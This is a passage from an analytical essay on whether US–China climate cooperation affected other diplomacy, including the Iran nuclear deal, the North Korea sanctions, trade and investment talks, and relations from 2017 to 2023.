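China's most concrete contribution concerned the heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for a bomb. The agreement required Iran to rebuild the reactor so that its plutonium output would drop from 10 kilograms a year to less than one, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Radio Zamaneh reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters China had proposed modifying the reactor. Wang had an interest in claiming credit, but the other governments did give China a leading role. The China Atomic Energy Authority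 and the US Department of Energy agreed to co-chair the working group, and the Chinese agency became its main contact with Iran, under the *Joint Statement of Intent Concerning the Arak Heavy Water Reactor* (Iran Watch, 2015).

One of the Americans involved, energy secretary Ernest Moniz, had a connection to climate work because his department ran clean-energy research with China. He met his Chinese and Iranian counterparts in Vienna in September 2015 to discuss the reactor (Beijing Review, 2015). But Moniz is a nuclear physicist, and his department also runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Those laboratories began a technical exchange with Chinese weapons scientists in 1994, and that exchange is a more likely model for Arak than anything the Climate Change Working Group did. Kerry led the American side in the nuclear talks as a whole, again as Secretary of State.

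Beijing was willing to link Iran to other issues. According to *A Nuclear Deal with Chinese Characteristics* (Scott 2015), it had tied its cooperation on Iran to American arms sales to Taiwan. If it had tied concessions on Iran to climate in the same way, a specialist on China's role would probably have noticed. Scott and Garver both discuss Beijing's motives at some length, and neither mentions climate.

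Zhao (2015) does not either, in *China and the Iranian Nuclear Negotiations*. This is more surprising, because he wrote three months after the Joint Announcement and devoted part of his article to US–China relations. He argued that a deal with Iran would help put those relations "on a new path" and make Washington less suspicious of China's ties in the Middle East. He expected cooperation on Iran to produce trust, and did not suggest that existing trust had made that cooperation possible.

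The Arak project outlived the climate partnership, but not by long. In April 2017 China and Iran were about to sign contracts for the redesign, and a Chinese spokesman said work was going smoothly in the group China co-chaired with the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *With nuclear deal holding, Iran and China sign reactor redesign contract*. Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement in May 2018. The head of Iran's nuclear agency later complained that China was slowing its work for fear of American sanctions, Lee reported.

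During Biden's presidency, China said it wanted to save the Iran nuclear deal, but CSIS's *China Headaches for Iran Deal* noted that China was absent from joint efforts to bring Iran back into compliance. After a new war with Iran began in February 2026, the Iranian foreign minister went to Beijing for talks. An analyst quoted by PBS saw the visit as coordination between China and Iran, with no real change in China's role.

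### The North Korea resolutions

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 6 January 2016 and launched a satellite a month later with ballistic missile technology. The Security Council replied on 2 March with resolution 2270, which the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2016) summarised. Earlier sanctions had aimed mainly at weapons and illicit trade, and this one also went after ordinary sources of income. The main measures were:

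- **Cargo:** every country had to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea on its territory, and stop its citizens from chartering ships or aircraft to the North, as the American Society of International Law explained.
- **Minerals:** North Korea could no longer sell gold, titanium ore, vanadium ore or rare earths. Its sales of coal, iron and iron ore also became illegal, with an important exception.
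- **Fuel:** countries could not supply aviation fuel, apart from narrow exemptions.

China voted for these sanctions on North Korea after nearly two months of argument. North Korean Economy Watch's *UNSC adopts new DPRK sanctions* (2016) quotes analysts at the European Council on Foreign Relations who thought that Beijing and Moscow had taken a big step. It also quotes Adam Szubin, a senior US Treasury official who visited Beijing that month, as saying that his counterparts had "very much taken the resolution to heart".

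An exception undid much of the March 2016 UN sanctions on North Korean coal and iron. North Korea could still sell both for "livelihood" purposes, a term the Chinese government did not define. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Why Did March 2016 U.N. Sanctions Not Curb China’s Imports of Coal*, an importer only had to give local customs a letter promising that the trade qualified. China bought about 22 million tonnes of North Korean coal in 2016, more than in the year before. The Research Service suggested that the deeper reason for the continued trade was China's doubt that economic pressure would make North Korea disarm. Xi had expressed a similar view beside Obama in November 2014, when he called for dialogue and a return to multilateral talks.

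North Korea tested another nuclear device on 9 September 2016. Resolution 2321, adopted on 30 November, replaced the open-ended exception for coal with a limit of 7.5 million tonnes or about $400 million a year, whichever was lower. It also banned sales of copper, nickel, silver, zinc and statues, which had earned the regime a good deal of money. Beijing had again protected part of the trade. The livelihood exception still applied to iron, and neither resolution limited crude oil, which North Korea got mostly from China.

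The time between each nuclear test and the next sanctions resolution gives a rough idea of how readily Beijing agreed.

| Nuclear test | Resolution | Adopted | Days after test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718 | 14 October 2006 | 5 |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874 | 12 June 2009 | 18 |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094 | 7 March 2013 | 23 |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270 | 2 March 2016 | 56 |
| 9 September 2016 | 2321 | 30 November 2016 | 82 |
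| 3 September 2017 | 2375 | 11 September 2017 | 8 |

The two longest delays occurred during the climate partnership. The longest followed a test six days after Obama and Xi joined the Paris Agreement together in Hangzhou, when climate goodwill should have been at its height. Beijing's anger over THAAD that autumn may have lengthened the delay.

Delays partly reflect how much Washington was asking for, and the 2016 resolutions went much further than earlier ones. But that can't fully explain the delays. In August 2017, two months after Trump's announcement on Paris, China voted to ban all North Korean coal exports. The September resolution, which limited oil supplies, passed in eight days. By then North Korea had tested missiles that might reach the American mainland, and Trump was threatening war. China conceded more under that pressure than it had during the best years of climate cooperation.

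No climate official is known to have worked on either 2016 resolution. The closest thing to a shared channel was Obama's private letter of March 2014, which raised both North Korea and climate. But presidents normally deal with both subjects, and China is not known to have made a concession on one in exchange for the other.

### The case that better relations helped

A defender of the official claim could accept all this and still argue that the overall relationship mattered. Officials who propose working with a rival take a risk, and the risk is smaller when their presidents are praising cooperation. In 2014 Hass could take a colleague to the Chinese embassy with a graph. Five years later Branstad got into trouble for defending American health programmes in China. At their news conference in November 2014, Obama thanked Xi for an "atmosphere of cooperation", according to the White House's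 *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2014). He said the climate deal showed what the two countries could do about "an urgent global challenge", and gave Ebola as another example. If climate was the part of the relationship that worked best, it presumably contributed something to that atmosphere.

The contrast between Ebola and COVID-19 makes it likely that good relations helped health cooperation. It is much weaker evidence about the role of climate, which was one of many things that changed between 2014 and 2019, along with both countries' trade policies and the American president. The argument that good relations helped is also weaker for nuclear weapons. China helped with Iran because it feared a war, and it agreed to its harshest measures against North Korea when relations with Washington were getting worse.

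Better evidence could come from the people who made the decisions. Rice's briefing papers for September 2014 would show whether she presented Ebola and climate to Beijing as parts of one package. Cui or another senior Chinese official might write in a memoir that Beijing sent the medical unit, or accepted the limit on coal, partly to protect the climate deal, or because the climate talks had changed its view of the Americans. It would also help to find a proposal that Beijing rejected before November 2014 and accepted on the same terms afterwards, with no new outbreak, nuclear test or summit in between. The coal limit does not qualify, because North Korea exploded another nuclear bomb before Beijing accepted it.

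## Trade and investment talks

Goodwill from the climate partnership should have spread easily to trade and investment, because companies in both countries stood to profit from almost any agreement. In November 2014 Obama and Xi announced two economic deals in Beijing, one on visas and one on tariffs for electronics. Many American executives had greater hopes for an investment treaty, which the two governments had been negotiating since 2008 but never finished.

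### Ten-year visas

Until November 2014, Chinese tourists and business travellers could get an American visa for at most a year. The presidents raised that limit to ten years, the longest US law allows, and raised the limit for students from one year to five. Kerry (2014), in *Remarks at a U.S. Visa Event*, promised on the day of the Joint Announcement that the ten-year visas were "here to stay".

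The visa talks began long before the climate partnership. US law requires officials to give foreigners, as far as practicable, the same visa terms their country gives Americans, so longer visas for Chinese travellers depended on Beijing. Law and Border's *U.S., China Agree on Longer Visa Validity* (2014), by an immigration lawyer, traces the negotiations back to a 2005 agreement on one-year visas, which China often failed to honour. In 2010 State Department inspectors feared that American consulates in China would be overwhelmed, and urged the ambassador to take up the matter personally. By December 2011 his successor, Gary Locke, had formally asked China for five-year visas, according to Business Traveller's *US hopes to issue five-year visas for Chinese travellers* (2011).

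In August 2014 the talks were still pending (China Daily, 2014), and an American consul general spoke of extending visas to two or three years. Three months later the two countries agreed on ten years. The secret climate talks were under way at the time, so the dates alone don't rule out a connection. But before Locke left Beijing early that year, he had reportedly urged Obama to intervene, and Law and Border suggests that both governments wanted something concrete to show at the summit.

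Each government also had its own reasons to agree. Chinese visitors spent $21.1 billion in the United States in 2013, and the White House hoped for nearly $85 billion a year by 2021. Beijing could claim credit among middle-class travellers, whose passports let them visit only 45 countries freely, compared with 174 for Americans. Both governments continued to screen every applicant, so neither had to admit anyone it would otherwise have refused.

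### Tariffs on electronics

The Information Technology Agreement (ITA) of 1996 abolished tariffs on a list of electronic goods among some members of the World Trade Organization. By 2012, when the United States joined talks to widen the agreement, the list still left out many newer products. The office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2013) said the talks stopped in July 2013 because other members thought China's position made progress impossible. They broke down again that November. Michael Froman, the trade representative, said China wanted to exempt more than 100 products. According to *US suspension of ITA talks is disappointing, minister says* (Li, 2013), China's commerce minister replied that such differences were normal and that the American decision to suspend the talks had surprised him.

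On the night of 10 November 2014, American and Chinese negotiators agreed to add more than 200 categories of goods to the Information Technology Agreement, including medical scanners and advanced semiconductors. As Lawrence and colleagues noted, this was a real concession by Beijing, which had been trying to protect its chipmakers. It comes closer to being evidence of spillover than the limit on North Korean coal does, because China had refused a wider agreement before the climate talks and accepted one as they ended.

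But China was also hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that week. The US Chamber of Commerce had repeatedly called a tariff deal "key to the success of China's APEC year", according to USTR's *What They're Saying* (2014). *U.S., China reach deal to expand free trade in tech products* (Smith, 2014) added that the deal suited China's existing strategy of moving from cheap assembly to more valuable products. China was already by far the largest exporter of this kind of equipment.

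The order of events also gives little support to the idea that cooperation spread from climate to trade. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* on the morning of 11 November, Ben Rhodes named visas and the ITA as the two priorities already "closed out", and listed climate among the subjects that Obama and Xi would discuss. Rhodes was keeping the climate deal secret, though, and Xi knew how close it was. Rhodes also said that the presidents had discussed the ITA at Sunnylands in 2013, so they had been pursuing it separately for well over a year.

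The wider talks resumed in Geneva and collapsed again in December 2014. Reuters' *WTO talks on duty-free trade in IT goods collapse* (2014) reports that several participants blamed a deadlock between China and South Korea over liquid crystal displays. Negotiators settled on a list of 201 products in July 2015 and completed the agreement that December. The WTO estimated that the agreement would free about $1.3 trillion of annual exports from tariffs, according to USTR's *U.S. and WTO Partners Announce Final Agreement on Landmark Expansion* (2015).

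### The investment treaty

An American company that wanted to make cars in China had to share ownership equally with a Chinese partner, and many other industries had their own limits. A bilateral investment treaty would have required each country to treat the other's investors much like its own, including when they first tried to enter the market. The Congressional Research Service's *A U.S.-China Bilateral Investment Treaty (BIT)* (2018) lists the other usual protections: compensation for seized property, freedom to move money out, neutral arbitration, and limits on demands that investors hand over technology or buy local parts.

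Chinese governments had long been wary of an investment treaty with the United States. CIA's *China-US* (1985) described an earlier attempt, begun in 1983, as "indefinitely stalled" because Beijing feared for its sovereignty. Talks resumed in 2008, and the biggest step forward came in July 2013, when China agreed to cover every stage of investment and to negotiate from a "negative list". Under a negative list, every sector is open except those a country names as closed or restricted, whereas a positive list opens only the sectors it names.

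China made this concession a month after Sunnylands and 16 months before the Joint Announcement. IISD's *China–United States BIT* reports that by early 2016 negotiators had met for 24 rounds and agreed on international arbitration, one of the issues that had worried Beijing in the 1980s. The main remaining dispute was over the negative lists.

In April 2015, Froman warned that a Chinese list resembling the country's existing investment rules would be "a major disappointment" (Froman (2015), in *Remarks by Ambassador Michael Froman to AmCham China and the U.S. Chamber*). The two governments first exchanged lists that June. China's revised list in September reportedly still named 35 to 40 sectors, though such counts are only a rough guide because a single entry can cover a whole industry. Froman said the two sides remained "a substantial distance" from the treaty they wanted.

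China then missed its own March 2016 deadline for a better offer. Reuters' *China misses deadline for 'negative list' investment offer to U.S* reported that Erin Ennis of the US-China Business Council suspected officials in Beijing were still arguing over how far to open the economy. China submitted the new list in June, and Treasury Secretary Jack Lew told reporters that "the jury is still out" on it. China also had complaints, mainly about American security reviews of Chinese takeovers, according to Lawder.

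The treaty missed one summit after another at which climate cooperation succeeded.

| Summit | Climate | Investment treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, November 2014 | Joint Announcement | Plan to start on negative lists in 2015 |
| Washington, September 2015 | Second joint statement | Revised lists, no breakthrough |
| Washington, March 2016 | Promise to sign the Paris Agreement | China misses its deadline |
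| Hangzhou, September 2016 | Both countries join the Paris Agreement | No deal |

By that November the negotiators were meeting every two weeks and hoping for an announcement at the next APEC summit, according to Inside U.S. Trade (*U.S.-China BIT negotiations intensify as administration aims to cement deal*, 2016). They had no final deal to announce there, and on 23 November Froman was still speaking of an "opportunity to advance discussions" (*Opening Plenary Remarks by Ambassador Froman at the 27th Joint Commission*, 2016).

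A finished investment treaty would still have needed 67 votes in the Senate. With 46 senators in the Democratic caucus, at least 21 Republicans would have needed to support an agreement with China in an election year. Chen (2016) reported in *Revised negative list under discussion* that Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, saw no chance of approval before Obama left office. Most experts thought the administration would use its remaining influence in Congress on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries that excluded China. In June 2017 Trump's Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said the investment treaty was not "at the very top of our agenda".

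Beijing may also have needed the treaty less as time passed. The Rhodium Group, a consultancy, estimated that Chinese companies invested $42.6 billion in the United States in 2016, about three times what American companies invested in China. Official American figures show the two flows as almost equal, because they omit many acquisitions and often attribute money to the financial centre it passed through. If Rhodium's estimate is more accurate, Chinese firms were getting much of what they wanted without Beijing having to open its own market.

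The investment treaty was very hard to negotiate, so its failure alone would be weak evidence against spillover. The timing strengthens that evidence, because China made its largest concession before the Joint Announcement, and the talks then stalled over the lists of sectors to be exempted during the best two years of climate cooperation.

### A development bank and too much steel

In 2014 China launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank to lend for roads, power stations and similar projects. American officials worried that the bank would weaken the World Bank and other institutions in which the United States had more influence. In public, they spoke mostly about standards. In Beijing that November, Froman said any new lender should match the existing development banks' standards on procurement and the environment.

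The administration privately urged its allies to stay out of the bank. The campaign failed in March 2015, four months after the Joint Announcement, when Britain said it would join. An American official complained to the Financial Times about London's "constant accommodation" of China. Germany, France and Italy followed Britain within days, and the bank began with 57 founding members, without the United States or Japan. The administration evidently did not hold back its opposition to protect the climate partnership, and the partnership had not made it much more comfortable with a new Chinese-led institution.

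The steel dispute looked more promising, because making less steel would also have cut carbon emissions. China produced about half the world's steel, and in 2015 it exported more than the United States made. American producers said state support kept unprofitable Chinese mills open, and in 2016 Washington imposed duties of more than 500 per cent on one type of Chinese steel.

Beijing had already decided it had too many steel mills. In February 2016 it announced plans to close 100–150 million tonnes of annual capacity over five years, and it expected 1.8 million steel and coal workers to lose their jobs. Washington could get only modest results beyond that. At Hangzhou the G20 leaders called for a global forum on excess capacity, which could share information and recommend policies but couldn't order any government to close a mill. The problem was still on Froman's agenda in November, and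 in 2018 Trump put tariffs on steel from most of the world.

### Friction over clean energy

Some Chinese climate officials hoped their work would help with trade. Dialogue Earth reported that after the Joint Announcement, the government climate centre headed by Li Junfeng suggested that China invest its foreign exchange reserves in American clean energy and infrastructure. The centre presented this as a way to reduce the trade "imbalances" between the two countries.

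The economics of the idea were doubtful. Leaving aside some small items, a country that spends more abroad than it earns must cover the difference with money from foreigners:

current account deficit = net inflow of foreign capital.

China already held much of its reserves in US government bonds. If it sold $10 billion of bonds to Americans and bought $10 billion of American wind farms from them, the net inflow of capital would be the same, so the trade deficit would not shrink. The investment might still have made the deficit less unpopular by creating jobs.

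It would also have needed Washington's consent. In 2012 Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, to give up four wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. The climate centre's suggestion came from the kind of officials who would be expected to carry cooperation into trade, but no agreement is known to have followed.

Trade in solar panels was already a source of conflict. The United States put duties on Chinese solar cells in 2012, after American manufacturers complained of subsidies and unfairly low prices, and China later put duties on American polysilicon, the raw material for most cells. In December 2014, a month after the Joint Announcement, the US Commerce Department set further duties, partly to cover Chinese panels built with Taiwanese cells. The timing came from American trade law rather than a decision by Obama to punish China. Companies can start such cases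 and officials must decide them by fixed deadlines, which left little room to consider the climate partnership. But the duties made solar power more expensive in the United States, which had just promised deeper emissions cuts.

The Environmental Goods Agreement was the most direct attempt to extend climate cooperation to trade. The United States, China and other WTO members began negotiating in July 2014 to abolish tariffs on products such as clean-energy equipment. In April 2015 Froman called it a way to "build on last year's historic announcement on climate". A deal would have served both countries' climate targets and helped their exporters. In November 2016 Froman was still urging China to improve its offer, and ministers meeting in Geneva that December failed to agree on which goods to include.

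### How far domestic policy explains the results

In most of these cases, the two governments agreed only to things that didn't require either to change its domestic economic policy in ways it didn't already want. The visa deal required no such change. On steel, Beijing accepted little beyond its own plan. The investment treaty would have required China to open protected industries, and Beijing also wanted the United States to ease its security reviews.

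The dispute over the infrastructure bank doesn't fit this pattern, because it was about who would lead in Asian finance, and joining the bank would have required no reform of the American economy. The ITA is a harder test. Beijing was resisting tariff cuts on more than 100 products in November 2013, so an observer applying the rule would have expected the talks to fail. Arguing that Beijing must have wanted the cuts because it later accepted them would be circular.

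The ITA and the investment treaty may have turned out differently because of who stood to gain inside China. Chinese electronics exporters would profit when other countries cut their tariffs, and they were a large industry well before Beijing changed its position. The investment treaty threatened companies that Beijing was sheltering from foreign competition, and offered less to any industry as powerful as electronics. According to Chen (2016), in *China, US talk on negative list positive*, some of the treaty's Chinese supporters hoped it would push through economic reforms that were needed anyway. They didn't get their way in about a year and a half of bargaining over the lists.

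## Climate cooperation as relations worsened, 2017–2026

The climate partnership did little for the trade talks, and the trade dispute became a trade war in 2018. By then the two presidents had stopped discussing climate at their meetings. Climate talks resumed in 2021, Beijing broke them off in 2022, the two governments revived them, and Washington gave them up again in 2025. These stops and starts make the period a better test than 2014–2016 of whether climate cooperation could survive or improve a bad relationship.

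### What polls and indexes show

If the partnership had improved relations generally, measurements from 2014 to 2016 should show some sign of it. Each spring the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in both countries whether they had a favourable view of the other country. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) gives the American figures, and Pew Research Center's *Topline Questionnaire* (2016) gives the Chinese ones.

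| Spring | Americans favourable to China | Chinese favourable to the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 36% | 40% |
| 2014 | 35% | 50% |
| 2015 | 38% | 44% |
| 2016 | 37% | 50% |

American opinion of China hardly changed after the Joint Announcement. The share of Democrats with a favourable view rose from 40 to 45 per cent in the first survey afterwards, then slipped to 42 per cent a year later, and changes this small within one party could easily be chance. Opinion rose more clearly in spring 2017, when 43 per cent of Americans had a favourable view. Climate diplomacy is an unlikely cause, because Trump was president by then and Republican opinion improved more than Democratic opinion.

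Chinese opinion improved, but the main rise came between spring 2013 and spring 2014, months before the Joint Announcement, so the announcement can't have caused it. The first survey after the announcement found a drop of six points. Chinese confidence in Obama followed the same pattern, rising from 31 per cent in 2013 to 51, then falling to 44 before recovering to 52. The presidents' agreement on refrigerants came during the main rise, but it's hard to believe that it won over a tenth of the Chinese public.

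Chinese suspicion of the United States also grew during the partnership. According to Pew Research Center's *Chinese Public Sees More Powerful Role in World*, 45 per cent of Chinese people saw American power as a major threat in 2016, up from 39 per cent in 2013. About half thought Washington was trying to stop China becoming its equal. Cooperation on climate may have been a poor way to change their minds, because only 34 per cent called climate change a major threat, the lowest share in any country in the survey.

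Measures of relations between the governments give even less support to the idea that climate cooperation spread. The China Story's *China and the Quad countries* uses an index that scores news events from −10 for extreme conflict, such as a declaration of war, to +10 for extreme cooperation, such as a military alliance. The US–China score rose from 1.3 in 2010 to 2.5 in 2012, then more than halved during Obama's second term, when climate cooperation was at its best. The China Story attributes the fall partly to China's removal of presidential term limits, but that happened in 2018, after Obama had left office, so the explanation is doubtful even if the numbers are right.

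Tsinghua University compiles another index from events reported in People's Daily and on the Chinese foreign ministry's website. Scores run from −9 to 9, and a score below −6 means that two countries are rivals. *How Do Political Tensions and Geopolitical Risks Impact Oil Prices?* (Mignon and Saadaoui, 2023) reports that the score for the United States fell sharply after the trade war began, then stayed in the rival range through the pandemic without another major shock.

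That stability comes partly from how the index is calculated. If *P* is last month's score and *N* is 9, the index multiplies the value of new good events by (*N* − *P*)/*N* and of new bad events by (*N* + *P*)/*N*. When the score is 6, a bad event counts for about 1.7 times its basic value. At −7 the same event counts for only 0.2 times its basic value, so another quarrel between countries that are already rivals barely lowers the score.

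*U.S.-China Tension* (Rogers, Sun and Sun, 2024) tracks the share of articles in seven American newspapers that discussed tension with China. It identifies peaks in 1999, 2001 and 2008, and several from 2018 onwards. At a workshop recorded in the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-China Tension* (2024), Bo Sun added a peak for the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. The gap between the 2008 and 2018 peaks began well before the climate partnership and outlasted it.

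Two papers that score political events between governments, *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) and *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025), also date the sharp decline in relations to after 2018. In the first, the US–China score returns to about where it was in the 1960s, before Nixon went to Beijing. Neither paper identifies 2014–2016 as a period of improvement. The second also warns that votes at the United Nations, often used to measure how well two governments get on, barely reflected the decline.

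Public opinion of the other country then fell sharply in both countries. The share of Americans with a favourable view of China dropped from 38 per cent in 2018 to 26 per cent in 2019 and 14 per cent in 2023, before recovering to 27 per cent in March 2026. Pew's switch from telephone to online surveys during this period exaggerates the drop. In spring 2020, when Pew used both methods, 27 per cent of respondents were favourable by telephone and 19 per cent online. The 2026 figure comes from an online survey, so American opinion may be closer to its level under Obama than it appears.

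Only 12 per cent of Chinese respondents viewed the United States positively in a Tsinghua poll of November 2022, according to Voronoi's *How Do Chinese Citizens Feel About Other Countries?*. In the Center for International Security and Strategy's *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), respondents thought Washington was trying to contain China but still supported trade with the United States.

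### What continued after 2017

Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Five weeks earlier, RealClearWorld's *U.S.-China Climate Relations* (2017) had argued that he had already taken climate off the bilateral agenda "completely", and that this removed a valuable confidence-building measure. If climate cooperation had been supporting the rest of the relationship, cooperation on other subjects should have declined soon afterwards.

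Cooperation on other issues continued at first. In the five months after the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement, China voted for its toughest sanctions yet on North Korea, senior officers from both countries signed an agreement on communication, and the two governments reaffirmed their promise on hacking. The trade war began the following year, over complaints much older than the climate partnership. Losing a source of goodwill might take more than five months to damage relations, but by 2018 relations were suffering for so many other reasons that nobody could isolate the effect of losing climate cooperation.

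Some official climate work continued in 2017. Wagner and Zou reported in *What's next for US-China climate cooperation?* that, on the eve of Trump's visit to Beijing that November, presidents and cabinet members no longer discussed the subject, but officials and scientists still had dozens of joint projects, many with multi-year work plans. The two governments held their eighth energy efficiency forum in Denver that October. The five research programmes of their Clean Energy Research Center were still running workshops, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had helped organise a meeting on cleaner ports in Tianjin.

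Projects that needed attention from senior people did worse. The mayor of Boston cancelled a US–China meeting on cities and climate because the federal government gave it too little support, then brought it back as a general international meeting. Wagner and Zou expected most programmes to carry on quietly until their money ran out, and work on coal, gas and nuclear power to get more attention than anything labelled "climate". Both had held senior posts in or close to government and wanted cooperation to continue, so they may have been too optimistic. But they named the meetings that had taken place, and credited the survival of some projects to trust that American and Chinese specialists had built over years of working together.

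Trust of this kind lasted through a change of president but, as Chen also observed, it stayed among the people who did the work.

American states and cities took over some of the public diplomacy. Governor Jerry Brown of California called Trump's decision "insane" and spent that week in China. He met Xi and reached agreements with the science ministry and with the provinces of Sichuan and Jiangsu, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Brown Discusses Climate Action with German Federal Minister for the Environment* (2017). The University of California and a company owned by Tsinghua University also announced plans for clean-technology funds. Brown had also joined the governors of New York and Washington in founding the US Climate Alliance, which soon had 13 states committed to the target Obama had announced in Beijing.

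The World Economic Forum's *Why China and California are trying to work on climate change* (2017) describes a new institute, unveiled at Tsinghua with Brown present, that would study policy and technologies such as cleaner coal. Brown later chaired a California–China climate institute at Berkeley, according to NewsChina's *Steady States (I)*.

Xi's meeting with a governor was unusual and suggests that Beijing wanted to keep some American climate contact alive. Beijing may also have enjoyed the contrast with Trump. But the arrangement could preserve only the climate work, because a governor can discuss carbon markets with a Chinese province but can't lift a tariff, send a warship or negotiate about hacking. If spillover depends on climate officials influencing people with power over other issues, California was even less able to produce it than Stern and Xie had been.

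### Kerry's separate track and Wang's oasis

President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in early 2021 and made Kerry his climate envoy, while Xie Zhenhua returned as China's envoy. In April they issued a joint statement in Shanghai, as *Positive Breakthroughs*, a NewsChina podcast episode, recounts. Relations were much worse than under Obama, and the two governments disagreed openly about whether climate could be kept separate from their other disputes.

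Washington wanted to keep climate separate from its other disputes with China. *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*, a Reuters report from September 2021, lists trade, human rights and the origins of COVID-19 among those disputes. As Secretary of State in 2014, Kerry had promised a similar separation.

There is a good case for Kerry's position that climate should be kept apart from other disputes. Greenhouse gases warm both countries whoever is to blame for the latest dispute, and they also harm countries that had no part in it. Two governments with this many grievances would always have a reason to stop climate talks if they let other disputes interrupt them. Keeping climate separate also protected the other subjects, because an envoy with no power over sanctions or arms sales could not trade them away for a better emissions target, as Kerry's critics at home feared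 he would.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi replied to Kerry by video link on 1 September 2021. He said that the American side wanted climate to be an "oasis", but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry*, 2021). He said the next move was up to Washington, and asked it to respond to two lists of grievances that Beijing had handed over that summer. The next day, Yang Jiechi, the Communist Party's senior foreign policy official, told Kerry that relations were in difficulty because of "a series of erroneous acts" by the United States (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry*, 2021).

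Wang's position is more reasonable than it sounded to many Americans. Under Kerry's arrangement, Washington would get Chinese help on a subject it cared about while still restricting Chinese companies and supporting Taiwan. Beijing could fairly ask why the Americans should choose which subject to protect. Climate was also never as separate in practice as Kerry hoped, since the United States had been putting duties on Chinese solar cells since 2012. Reuters' *China-US climate cooperation inseparable from wider trade issues* (2021) reported that a week after Wang spoke, Wang Shouwen, a Chinese vice-minister of commerce, also argued that low-carbon cooperation could not be separated from the two countries' trade disputes, though he thought it would help both meet their targets and increase their trade.

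The oasis remark may be a prediction of reverse spillover, in which relations get so bad that officials stop taking risks for joint projects and the projects decline. Or it may be linkage, with Beijing threatening to withhold climate cooperation until Washington dealt with the lists. In the ministry's English text the oasis turns to desert "sooner or later", while Reuters has Wang saying it could happen "very soon", which sounds more like a threat. The metaphor also obscures who would be acting, since someone has to decide to cancel a meeting.

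In the Chinese ministry's paraphrase, Kerry replied that climate work could "create opportunities" for dealing with other difficulties between the two countries. This was the old argument that cooperation spreads, and it undercut his request to keep climate separate. Beijing could answer that if climate cooperation ought to help the rest of the relationship, bad conduct elsewhere ought to affect climate. In the State Department's account, as Reuters reported it, Kerry told Wang that China should do more to cut emissions.

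For a while Kerry seemed to be right. In November 2021 he and Xie issued a joint declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow and announced a new working group. The United States had not met most of Wang's demands. But one of them had been the release of Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, and she had flown home in September after the United States settled the criminal case against her. Some Chinese officials may therefore have felt that linkage was working.

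### Eight channels

On 2 August 2022 US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Three days later China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that China was cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending five other kinds of cooperation, with climate last on the list (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). Kerry protested that suspending climate cooperation would punish the whole world rather than the United States.

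| Channel | Beijing's step | First clear return | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Suspended | November 2022 | 3 |
| Work against illegal drugs | Suspended | November 2023 | 15 |
| Defence policy talks | Cancelled | January 2024 | 17 |
| Meetings on safety at sea | Cancelled | April 2024 | 20 |
| Return of illegal immigrants | Suspended | June 2024 | 22 |
| Talks between theatre commanders | Cancelled | September 2024 | 25 |
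| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Suspended | Unclear | – |
| Work against transnational crime | Suspended | Unclear | – |

The dates mark different kinds of events. For drugs, the date is when Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation, and their officials first met as a working group two months later. For immigrants, it is when a charter flight took 116 people back to China, though officials must have begun cooperating earlier. Police and legal cooperation happens case by case and mostly out of public view, so it has no obvious restart date.

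Climate talks between the US and China resumed about a year before any other suspended cooperation. Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November 2022, while the annual UN climate conference was under way in Egypt, and Kerry and Xie resumed formal talks at the conference within days. Beijing could restart climate talks without showing its forces to the Americans or handing over evidence, and doing so spared it some of the blame it would have received from poorer countries there.

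In August 2022 Beijing stopped climate talks over an unrelated dispute about Taiwan, which supports Wang's doctrine. Under Obama, Beijing had let climate work continue through the indictment of its officers, the patrols near its islands and the dispute over missile defences. But Taiwan matters more to Beijing than any of these, and by 2022 there was less left in the relationship to protect. Kerry had also said publicly how much he valued the climate talks, which made them an obvious thing for Beijing to take away.

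Kerry and Xie resumed climate talks in November 2022, but military talks remained suspended for more than a year afterward. The early return of climate talks is more encouraging for Kerry, because it means the damage from the worst dispute in years was temporary, but it is evidence against spillover. The balloon incident in February 2023 makes the comparison less clean because it set back all the channels. Still, most of the other channels reopened only after Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, which suggests that the summit led to their reopening.

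To restore drug cooperation, Washington removed a forensic institute linked to China's police ministry from its export blacklist, although, as Pacific Forum noted, the reason for blacklisting the institute had not changed. Beijing had successfully linked drug cooperation to the export restrictions. Washington is not known to have made a comparable concession for the return of the climate talks.

### Sunnylands again

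In early November 2023 Kerry and Xie met at Sunnylands, where Obama and Xi had agreed on refrigerants ten years before. Shi reported in the South China Morning Post that the two governments published identical statements hours before Biden and Xi met. China made what the newspaper called a landmark pledge on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from coal mines, gas pipes and farms. It promised nothing new on coal, its largest source of emissions.

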